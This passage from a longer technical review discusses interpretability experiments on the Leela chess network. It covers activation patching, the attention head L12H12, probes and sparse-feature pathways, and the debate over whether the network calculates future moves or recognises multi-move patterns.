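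Storage is a further problem for the merging method. Ma and Sojoudi note that an exact depth-first search must distinguish 2^N possible sets of visited nodes in a graph of N nodes, so the network's vectors have to grow roughly in proportion to N. That is manageable for the 41-node graphs that Saparov and colleagues used. But in chess, 30 legal moves at each turn give 27,000 sequences of three moves, and a network could not keep a separate entry for every position a few moves further on. Backward chaining needs much less storage because it keeps only a single line. It also more closely matches what Jenner and colleagues found in Leela, where some attention heads carry information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first.

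## How Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one

Jenner and colleagues found that, on hard tactical puzzles, Leela's network represents the 3rd move of the winning line while choosing the 1st. Its choice also depends on information it stores on the square where the 3rd move lands. They based these conclusions on experiments in which they changed the activations of single squares, cut connections inside attention heads, and trained a probe to predict the 3rd move. The network looks ahead in this way even though its developers trained it to win chess games, where it can rely heavily on heuristics. Researchers trained the path-finding networks in order to study them, on tasks that a single algorithm can solve.

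One of their puzzles illustrates all of these experiments. Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and it is White's turn.

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check.
2. Black's pawn takes the knight. Black has no other reply, because White's queen keeps the king from escaping to g8.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4. The pawn has left the h-file, so the rook attacks the king and gives checkmate.

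The knight move is the only one that wins, though at first it seems to lose a knight for nothing. Leela's network finds it in one forward pass.

### How the network scores a move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reran the experiments on the same 15-layer network and reported that it has closer to 95 million parameters than 109 million.

The network keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It builds the first version of each vector from the piece on that square, general facts such as castling rights, and a list of the squares that some kind of piece could reach from there in one move. The network therefore does not have to learn the basic geometry of chess. The input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's instead of white or black, and always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

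Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. Each head has one weight for every ordered pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096, so the whole network computes about 1.5 million weights in a forward pass. Any square can receive information from any other, whereas in most language models a word can receive it only from earlier words. The feed-forward blocks are only a third of the usual width, so Leela relies unusually heavily on attention. A component specific to Leela, called smolgen, also adjusts the attention scores using the whole board. Jenner and colleagues studied the resulting weights but not how the network computes them.

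After the last layer, the policy head gives each possible move a score:

score(a → b) = s_a · t_b

The policy head computes a vector s_a from square a, where the move starts, and a vector t_b from square b, where the piece lands. The move's score is the dot product of the two vectors. The policy head then rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining scores to probabilities.

The score of the knight move therefore depends on the final vectors of just two squares, the one the knight leaves and g6. Information the network computes about a rook on h4 can affect the score only if it reaches one of those two squares before the last layer.

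Leela scores the present move from its source and target squares, which suggested that it might also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves use. Lin and colleagues later found a similar pattern for the present move in the newer BT4 network, where the information that decides a move gathers on its source and target squares through the layers.

### Puzzles that a weak network cannot solve

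Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They wanted positions where heuristics would probably fail, and started from 900,000 tactical puzzles that Lichess had generated from human games. In each puzzle only one move keeps the player's advantage, and Lichess supplies the principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long. They then kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

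- A much weaker network gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The weak network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply, the 2nd move.

The weak network is Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, roughly 1/280 as many as Leela. If it can find a move, the move probably doesn't require look-ahead. The second test is needed because the experiments look for one particular line of play. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing one of many wrong lines, and researchers would not know which to look for. The third test ensures that the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. If the opponent had two good replies, the best 3rd move might depend on which one they chose, and there would be no single future move to find.

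About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues used the same weak network but describe the thresholds a little differently, as under 5% for the first move and over 70% for the reply. They ended up with 23,601 puzzles.

The choice of puzzles greatly affects what the results mean. In a forum post about the project, Jenner and colleagues report that their early experiments, on puzzles they had not yet filtered with the weak network, gave noisy results and often small effects. Discarding the easy puzzles immediately made the results cleaner. They chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles, not by tuning them on experimental results, but they decided to filter this way because of those early results. They also mention, anecdotally, that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. The experiments can therefore show that Leela sometimes looks ahead,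 but they give little idea of how often it does so in a normal game.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. Usually the player sacrifices a piece there and the opponent takes it, as happens on g6 in the knight puzzle. Sacrifices are probably harder for the weak network, so the filter keeps more of them. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

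### Choosing the corrupted boards

When the team used another random puzzle as the corrupted board, many parts of the network seemed important, which did not help them locate anything. Small changes made to the board by hand worked much better if they subtly altered the best move. The team used the weak network to find such changes automatically.

For each puzzle they generated a few hundred candidates by adding one pawn to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. They dropped illegal positions and then kept a candidate only under these conditions:

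- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's evaluation of the position, its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, rises by no more than 0.1.

The last condition excludes changes that make the old move worse only by making another move very good, such as putting the opponent's queen where the player can take it. They picked the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

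In the knight puzzle, the changed square is h6, where a pawn blocks the rook's path from h4 to h8. The rook can no longer give mate, so the knight sacrifice fails. But the pawn doesn't attack g6 and has no obvious connection with the knight. It should therefore have little effect on a network that relies on heuristics about the knight move itself, and a large effect on one that takes the rook's later move into account. An enemy pawn that attacked g6 directly would be a poor choice, because it would probably affect both networks.

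Selecting changes this way focuses the experiment on whatever makes Leela stronger than the weak network. That could be look-ahead, but Leela is 280 times as large and could also have learned much better heuristics. The evidence for look-ahead has to come from where in Leela the changes matter.

### Patching the square where the 3rd move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

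In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes as one goes up through the layers:

1. In an early layer it is h6. This has to be so, because h6 is the only square on which the two inputs differ.
2. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land on the 3rd move.
3. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands on the 1st move. The architecture makes this unsurprising too, since the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from g6.

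The h4 square is empty in the puzzle position, and nothing in the network's architecture, input or output gives it a special role. The patched vector comes from a board where a rook on h4 would not give mate, and all the other squares, including h6, keep their original vectors at that layer. The large effect is what one would expect if the h4 vector contained information about whether the rook move works.

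The same pattern appears on average. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, usually 61 of them, leaving out the corrupted square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maximum effects average only 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever other square turned out to have the largest effect.

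The effect would be trivial if the 3rd move's target were often the corrupted square itself, so the patching experiment excludes puzzles with that kind of overlap. When Sandmann and colleagues reran the experiment, 12,080 of the 20,670 solved puzzles with a usable corrupted board remained after these exclusions. They found the same pattern in the original Leela network with its game history, so the fine-tuning that removed the history did not create it.

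The average effect hides large differences between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and thought the lack of an effect was often reasonable, though Jenner conceded that this might not persuade readers. He guesses that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that in some positions its heuristics are enough to choose the move, so interfering with the look-ahead makes no difference.

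In puzzles where the opponent's move (the 2nd move) lands on a square of its own, patching that square has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may not need to store much about them. And if the patch removes information about the opponent's best reply, the network has no grounds to rate the 1st move lower, so that move's log odds should not fall. They also do not know why the network seems to store the important information mainly on target squares, such as h4, and much less on source squares, such as d4.

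A commenter on the forum post objected that a network that had only learned to recognise the whole knight-and-rook pattern would also depend on the information at h4.

### A head that carries information back to the 1st move

Information on h4 can influence the knight move's score only if it reaches g6 or the knight's own square. To find how it gets there, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

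In attention, the square that receives information is called the query and the square that supplies it is called the key. Jenner and colleagues noticed that L12H12 often has a large weight with the 1st move's target as the query and the 3rd move's target as the key. In the knight puzzle, this weight controls how much information g6 receives from h4. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this weight is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although the network processes both squares at the same time.

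In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 all at once had a much smaller effect, so it is unlikely that the single weight matters only because zeroing disturbs the network in some general way. The result also fits the patching results, in which the important square is the 3rd move's target around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target after layer 12.

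The effect is remarkably large for a change to one number out of 1.5 million, but it varies between puzzles. In the great majority of them, cutting the connection has an effect of less than 1.5. Some of those puzzles may not depend on look-ahead, and in others the information may reach the 1st move's square through other heads.

This finding also depends more on the type of puzzle than the others do. In the roughly 3,800 puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and zeroing the 4,095 other weights does more damage than zeroing the single one. Patching the whole head also has much less effect in these puzzles, so L12H12 may have a different function there. In principle, it could be sending the information to the 2nd move's square, which is the same as the 1st move's square in most of the dataset. Jenner and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection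 from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target in these puzzles, and the effect was even smaller. The evidence that L12H12 carries look-ahead information is therefore good for sacrifices like the one on g6 and weak elsewhere.

The value head shares all 15 layers with the policy head, so information about the 3rd move should affect the evaluation of the position as well as the choice of move. Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments, measuring the log odds of winning instead, and found the same patterns. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, so this head is about as important for the evaluation as for the choice of move. Another attention head, L14H3, was also very important to the value head.

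### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

To evaluate the rook move, the network also has to account for what a rook on h4 would do. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that seem suited to this because their weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "rook head", for example, a square exchanges information mainly with the squares that a rook could reach from it. From attention patterns in random positions, they identified 78 such heads out of 360 (22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook heads), spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

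The evidence of heads for other pieces was weaker, and the analysis left them out. Separate heads seem to handle pawn moves and pawn captures, which follow different rules. The network has at most a handful of queen heads and probably combines rook and bishop heads instead.

Lin and colleagues found related structure in BT4 with another method. They replaced each attention layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active on any one square, and then checked the features against the rules of chess. One feature in layer 5 is active on squares that the player's knight can reach, and this held in every case they checked where the feature was active. A feature in layer 8 does the same for bishops and is right 98.7% of the time. These features describe moves available in the present position, so they are not evidence of look-ahead by themselves, but they do suggest that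 tracking how pieces move is a regular part of how Leela networks work.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the heads also handle moves that a piece could make later. For each puzzle, they took the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and set to zero every weight that carries information out of that move's target square. They left the connection between the move's source and target squares intact so that the network could still represent the move itself, but not its consequences.

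In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking information from flowing out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except to d4. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but these heads could no longer pass on that a rook there attacks the king. The knight puzzle only illustrates the method, but the experiment used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there was something left to work out after it.

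In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or cutting the flow out of a random square, had little effect. This rules out the explanation that interfering with that many heads in any way would cause the same drop.

This effect is the most widespread, but also the least specific. For a rook move, the ablation removes up to 63 weights in each of 29 heads, more than 1,800 in total, while the L12H12 experiment removes one. As Jenner and colleagues point out, the heads probably have many simpler uses. They could pass facts about the current board from h4 to other squares, such as whether an enemy piece guards h4, and the ablation would remove those facts along with any information about the future.

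### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter, but not whether the network represents the 3rd move itself. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. If the head can match the 1st move's target square with the 3rd move's, a probe of the same form should be able to learn the same matching.

The probe predicts the target square of the 3rd move, t₃, from the target square of the 1st, t₁:

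P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

- h_y is the network's vector for a candidate square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is its vector for the 1st move's target square.
- U and V are matrices that the probe learns. Each turns a vector of 768 numbers into one of 32.
- c is a learned bias.
- The softmax runs over all 64 squares and turns their scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

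In the knight puzzle, t₁ is g6. The probe computes V h_g6, a list of 32 numbers, and scores each of the 64 squares y by taking the dot product of V h_g6 and U h_y. If h4 gets the highest score, the probe is correct. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in h_g6 and h_y separately. An attention head computes its scores in the same way, with its query and key matrices in place of V and U. The probe requires t₁ as an input, which comes from Leela's own output.

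A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the 3rd move's starting square given its target square. Once the first probe has predicted h4, the second should predict d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. Guessing at random among the 64 squares would give 1.6%. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15 ± 2%. A random network still passes on some information about where the pieces stand, which the probe can use, but the probe clearly can't predict the 3rd move from that alone. Sandmann and colleagues reached up to 90% on their solved puzzles with the original network.

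The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced. In an ordinary position, there may be no single 3rd move to predict. The random network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A network that has learned chess will represent many useful facts about the present position, such as the squares from which a rook could give check, and a probe might combine those facts into a good guess about the 3rd move. A harder test would compare Leela with a trained network that cannot solve the puzzles.

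Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. The team also tried to connect it to the network's behaviour by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations. They have no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe makes Leela choose a different move. So the probe finds information about the future move, and the interventions show that the network depends on something on that move's square, but no experiment directly shows that this is the information the probe finds. The simplest explanation is that it is, because the probe and the interventions point to the same squares and similar layers, and because the probe imitates a head that the network uses.

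### From the parts to an algorithm

Together, the results suggest roughly the following sequence in the knight puzzle. Over many layers, rook heads pass on information about what a rook on h4 would attack. By about layer 10, the vector for h4 contains information that bears on whether the knight move is good. In layer 12, L12H12 copies some of that information to g6, and the policy head then gives the knight move a high score.

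The rook heads carry information from h4 to squares such as the king's, and the result must then return to h4 or go on to g6. The experiments do not trace this second step, or show why h4 becomes a candidate when the rook on d4 has many other moves.

The largest gap concerns the opponent's reply, the 2nd move of the line. In the puzzle position, Black's pawn is still on h7, between h4 and the king, so a rook on h4 would not give check. The rook move works only because the pawn will have captured on g6 by then. A network that calculates the line has to account for this capture, but it is the one move for which Jenner and colleagues found no clear trace. They found a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but did not investigate it far enough to include it in the paper.

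All of the experiments follow one line of play, the principal variation, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. The team informally tried a few positions with two winning first moves but did not study them systematically. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later used the same fine-tuned network to study alternative lines and moves beyond the third.

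## How far ahead Leela looks, and whether it calculates or recognises patterns

Jenner and colleagues tested only the 3rd move. Cruz extended their experiments to the 5th and 7th moves, the player's third and fourth turns, and found that Leela's choice of the 1st move sometimes also depends on them. The effect is weaker for later moves and varies greatly with the squares the moves land on.

### Sorting puzzles by their squares

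Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering the squares in the order moves first land on them. In the knight puzzle, the knight goes to g6, the pawn captures it there, and the rook goes to h4. g6 is square 1 and h4 is square 2, so the label is 112.

| Label | What happens |
|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player's next move goes to another square |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there |
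| 123 | All three moves land on different squares |
| 11223 | The player gives up a piece on one square, then another piece on a second square, and the 5th move lands on a third |

For the 5th move, Cruz reused the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. Few of those reach a 7th move, so the tests of that move use a new set of about 2,200 puzzles with a looser filter. The filter allowed puzzles where the weak network gave the right first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer required the opponent's reply to be obvious. The results for the 7th move are therefore less clean.

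Patching the square where the 5th move lands lowers the odds of the correct 1st move considerably in 11223 puzzles, moderately in 11234 puzzles and hardly at all in 11233 puzzles. Patching the 7th move's square has a small effect in most types. Probe accuracy also falls with each later move by the player in puzzles of type 1123456, and for the 7th move it is only slightly better than that of a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence is good for the 5th move in some types of puzzle but marginal for the 7th.

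The probes also detected the opponent's moves, which had not shown up clearly in the earlier experiments. In 12345 puzzles, a probe could predict the landing squares of the 2nd and 4th moves with high accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from information in the current position, since the 2nd move is nearly forced in these puzzles and even the random network predicts it fairly well. Patching the opponent's squares still had little effect on the choice of move. The network therefore holds some information about the opponent's replies, but how it uses that information is unknown.

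### The same heads at different distances

The attention head L12H12 carries information back to the 1st move's square from the 3rd move's square, and also from the squares of later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it also carries a little information from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's square.

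The effect of patching a move's square depends most on how that square relates to the squares of the two moves before it. Suppose the player moves to square A, the opponent replies on B, and the player's next move lands on C. Patching C has the largest effect when the opponent captured on A (the pattern AAC), a smaller one when all three squares differ (ABC), and the smallest when the player captures the piece that has just moved (ACC). This order holds for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th, AAC and ABC have about the same effect.

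L12H12 mostly follows the same order. In 11223 puzzles, where the pattern AAC occurs twice, the head mainly carries information from the later occurrence. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles. AAC occurs only at the end of these, so the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd move's square instead.

The way attention works may explain both the reuse and the selectivity. A head's weight between two squares depends on their vectors, and the calculation has no separate input for the move number. If the 5th-move square after a second sacrifice has a vector similar to that of the 3rd-move square after a first sacrifice, the head will copy information from either. If the squares are related in some other way, their vectors may not match the patterns the head has learned to respond to. Cruz's results fit this explanation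 but do not test it directly.

L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in those that do not. L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in some types of five-move puzzles it has more effect than L12H12. There it again mainly carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square.

The results suggest that Leela does something between general calculation and recall of memorised combinations, with parts that work at several distances but only in certain kinds of position. It uses one head for the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves, which would not be expected if it had memorised whole combinations. But it also has separate heads for mates and for winning a queen, and a general procedure for calculating variations would not need these. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether this is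 planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Two lines of play at once

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions with two roughly equal first moves. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and each later move in both lines at least 70%. Neither line could end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. About 600 of Lichess's 4 million puzzles met these and a few other conditions.

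In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the square of B's 3rd move often raised the odds of A's 1st move, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line, and the four types of puzzle tested had only 36 to 111 examples each. Still, the results show that information about a move the network may never play can affect its current choice between two moves.

This does not require the network to compare the two lines internally, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's raw score by 1 and changes nothing else, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%. The experiment therefore shows that each move's score depends on its own follow-up. The comparison could happen entirely in the last step, when the policy head converts the scores to probabilities.

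Head L12H12 seems to handle the two lines separately. When both have the pattern AAC, it carries information from each line's 3rd move to that line's own 1st move, with little exchange between the lines. The separation was less clear in positions with two different mates in two, where the head also linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. Cruz had to compose these positions by hand because Lichess had no suitable ones. Leela did not always choose a mate in them, even in fairly simple ones.

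Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that used the value head, which avoids the problem of probabilities adding up to 1. In a few positions with two winning first moves, interfering with one of them left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both made it collapse. Jenner thought this looked like a logical "or", or like taking the maximum of two values, which is what a search does with the player's options. But adding up the evidence from both lines could look much the same, since a winning probability already close to 1 barely rises when a second win is available. The team tried this only briefly and never ran a systematic experiment.

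### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues used their sparse features, which replace BT4's feed-forward blocks as well as its attention layers, to study how the network arrives at each of its candidate moves. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. To trace how the network arrives at a particular move, they then did the following:

1. Remove one active feature at a time and record how much the probability of the move changes.
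2. Keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example.
3. Remove each of these again and record how the later features change. Link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%.

Lin and colleagues call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, so the king cannot capture it. BT4 gives the checkmate only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking a knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for an exchange of queens.

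The pathway for the mating move contains information that makes sense in chess terms. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Cutting all three connections lowers the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. It is active on g7, where the knight blocks the rook's path, and inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that pawn too, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

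White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but it seems to prevent the network from settling on it. Removing the pawn from the board raises the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and leaving it there but removing the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think the network overrates the safety that the pawn gives White's queen and king, and so leans towards more conservative moves. Their tests of this explanation produced changes in the expected direction, but much smaller ones. For example, steering a feature connected with queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's effect is therefore still unexplained.

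The pathways of different moves share few features. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. It fell to 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features by an average of 67.1% within the same pathway and 1.8% in the other move's pathway.

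They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, but separate pathways may not be separate lines of play. The policy head scores each move from its source and target squares, so a network that used only heuristics about the current position might also compute different moves largely separately. The overlap was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square, which suggests the squares account for some of the separation.

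Better evidence of look-ahead comes from a single example, the knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues also used. In BT4, the pathway for the knight move includes a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack. An attention feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. The two teams reached similar results with different networks and methods, so either result is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

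### Whether this amounts to search

Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires a network to produce several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. Cruz's positions provide evidence that the network produces several plans, since it represents the beginnings of two lines and scores the first move of each using information about that move's follow-up. The policy head selects between them by giving the highest probability to the move with the highest score.

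The evidence is weakest on evaluation, because neither study shows that a line's score depends on an estimate of the position it leads to. A network could have learned separately that A's first move is strong when certain conditions hold around one set of squares, and that B's first move is strong when other conditions hold elsewhere. Patching B's third-move square would then lower B's score in the same way, even though the network had never evaluated an outcome.

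The mate-in-one position gives reason to doubt that BT4 reliably evaluates outcomes. A program that examined the position after the queen's capture would find that Black has no legal move and would disregard everything else. BT4 appears to weigh the attack on h7 against the safety of its own pieces. But Lin and colleagues found that BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so such failures are rare. The results are compatible with BT4 roughly searching a few lines in some positions, but they do not establish that it does.

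### The argument for multi-move patterns

The forum commenter who objected to Jenner and colleagues' interpretation posts as p.b. and argues that Leela recognises patterns that extend over several moves. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a 2024 exchange with Jenner, p.b. uses the knight puzzle as an example. A network might first learn that the knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it would also suggest the move in positions where the combination fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions:

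- A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check.
- A black knight on g2 guards h4, so it can capture the rook.

Such a network must use information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching h4 would make it less likely to choose the knight move, as it does in Leela. In p.b.'s view, the methods of Jenner and colleagues cannot distinguish such a network from one that calculates, even in principle, because any network that solves the puzzle must process the same information.

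Look-ahead and pattern recognition differ in how they generalise. For p.b., look-ahead is a general procedure that goes through the likely moves and assesses the positions they lead to. It can detect that a bishop blocks the mate even if the network has never encountered that exception, whereas a network that recognises patterns has to learn each exception from examples.

Jenner replied that the difference between recognising patterns and looking ahead is a matter of degree. A network that has seen a bishop on h6 block mate by a rook on h4 might not generalise even to a rook on h3. Or it might generalise to any rook mate along the h-file, to all rook mates, or even to cases where the rook traps a queen. Jenner saw no point in this progression at which pattern recognition becomes look-ahead. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, since some of its attention heads work in a broad range of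 positions. Cruz's later finding that the head L12H12 works at several distances fits this view.

Jenner and p.b. also defined look-ahead differently. By Jenner's broad definition, a network that uses the rook's later move to choose the knight move is looking ahead, however it learned to do so. p.b. uses the term only for a procedure that also works in unfamiliar positions. The experiments on h4 are good evidence of look-ahead in Jenner's sense, but much weaker evidence of it in p.b.'s.

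### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems. These often look unlike positions from real games, and composers usually try to make the first move hard to guess, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle. From 193,704 problems on the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, p.b. kept 1,895 that follow the normal rules and have only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only the winning side's moves.

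The test compares the move Leela picks with the chance of winning that its value head predicts. If the network picks the right move because it has found the mate, the value head should also predict a very likely win. If it picks the move because similar moves tend to work, the predicted chance of winning might not be especially high.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% when it found the move and about 30% when it did not. The average for problems where it found the move hardly varied with the length of the mate. When White had far less material than Black, the average prediction fell to around zero, even when Leela had found the move. Leela found the first move more often in longer mates, which are normally harder for humans and search programs.

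From these results, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The results do show that Leela usually had not worked out the win in these problems. But p.b. also mentions another explanation for the result for longer mates. The composer of a short problem has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move of a short mate is probably more unusual.

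Jenner's main reply was that the problems were too hard for the test. He suspected that in many of them Leela had not found the combination and got the first move right partly by luck, because it was a natural move to play. Low predicted chances of winning would then be unsurprising, and would reveal little about positions where Leela does find the combination. His team had discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve, so that a correct first move was evidence that Leela had found the tactic. p.b. had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but worried that critics would object to a test made of puzzles chosen because networks are bad at them.

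The unsolved problems are also difficult to interpret, because Sandmann and colleagues argue that learned preferences can override a solution that look-ahead has found.

By the end of the exchange, p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than it had first seemed. p.b. accepted that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela mostly recognises patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. But he objected to using such unusual problems to rule out a larger role. They still disagreed about whether there is a meaningful boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition.

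The test would be more informative on the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected. On those puzzles, the interventions on L12H12 lowered the predicted chance of winning as well as the odds of the correct move, so the value head uses some of the same information as the policy head. Comparing the value head's predictions for solved puzzles with those for closely matched positions where the combination fails would show whether its predictions also depend on the combination working.

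### Whether longer lines are harder

On mates from real games, the relationship between length and difficulty is the reverse of what p.b. found. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on Lichess puzzles:

| Length of the mate, in the player's moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

A network that calculates and sometimes goes wrong should be less accurate on longer combinations, but so should one that recognises patterns, because a longer combination has more conditions to satisfy and any particular one occurs less often in training. The accuracy figures alone therefore cannot settle whether Leela calculates or recognises patterns, whether accuracy rises or falls with length.

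Simple endgames allow a more exact test, because computers have solved them and the winning and drawing moves are known. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller checked Leela's moves in every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it threw away a win or a draw. The table shows results for three of these endgames, from an older Leela network than the ones in the look-ahead studies.

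| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the policy network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| One pawn each | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

The network alone is wrong in fewer than one in 200 of these positions, but where it goes wrong bears on the dispute. For a winning position, Haque and colleagues measured depth as the number of moves by both players until mate. For a drawn position, they used the longest mate that could follow a losing move. In queen against rook, the policy network made mistakes even at shallow depths, where 400 simulations corrected all of them. Its mistakes were also more frequent at depths with fewer positions, and the other four-piece endgames showed a similar pattern.

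Leela's errors increase as positions become rarer, which suggests that the network depends on having seen enough similar examples. If it relied mainly on calculation, it should make the fewest errors in shallow positions. This evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted the positions that exist at each depth, not those in Leela's training data. They leave counting the training positions to future work.

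In one of their examples, the policy head missed a win that looking one move ahead with the same network's value head would have found. Moving the queen to g1 wins, while moving it to a1 only draws. The policy head gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% against 9.7%. But the value head, run on the position after each move, gave 0.35 for the winning move and 0.01 for the drawing one.

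These mistakes are consistent with the evidence of look-ahead in tactical puzzles, because a four-piece endgame has few of the forced captures that L12H12 responds to. But they are evidence against the idea that the network has a general procedure for calculating a few moves ahead and applies it wherever it would help.

Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players of a chosen rating, provides a little more evidence. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) measured how far the attention heads that affect a move shift towards later layers as the rating is raised. Relative to the shift for the best alternative move, the shift was about the same for mates in one, two and three, but several times larger for knight forks. The type of tactic therefore mattered more than the length of the line, although the shift does not directly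 measure how many steps the network calculates.

### An experiment that would separate the two

p.b. proposed an experiment based on what a network has been trained on. Train one to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate. Remove one tactical theme from the examples of forced mates, but leave it in the examples of best moves. The network can then still play the combination. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow its own moves to the end and predict the mate. If it recognises patterns, it has never learned to connect this one with mate and should miss it.

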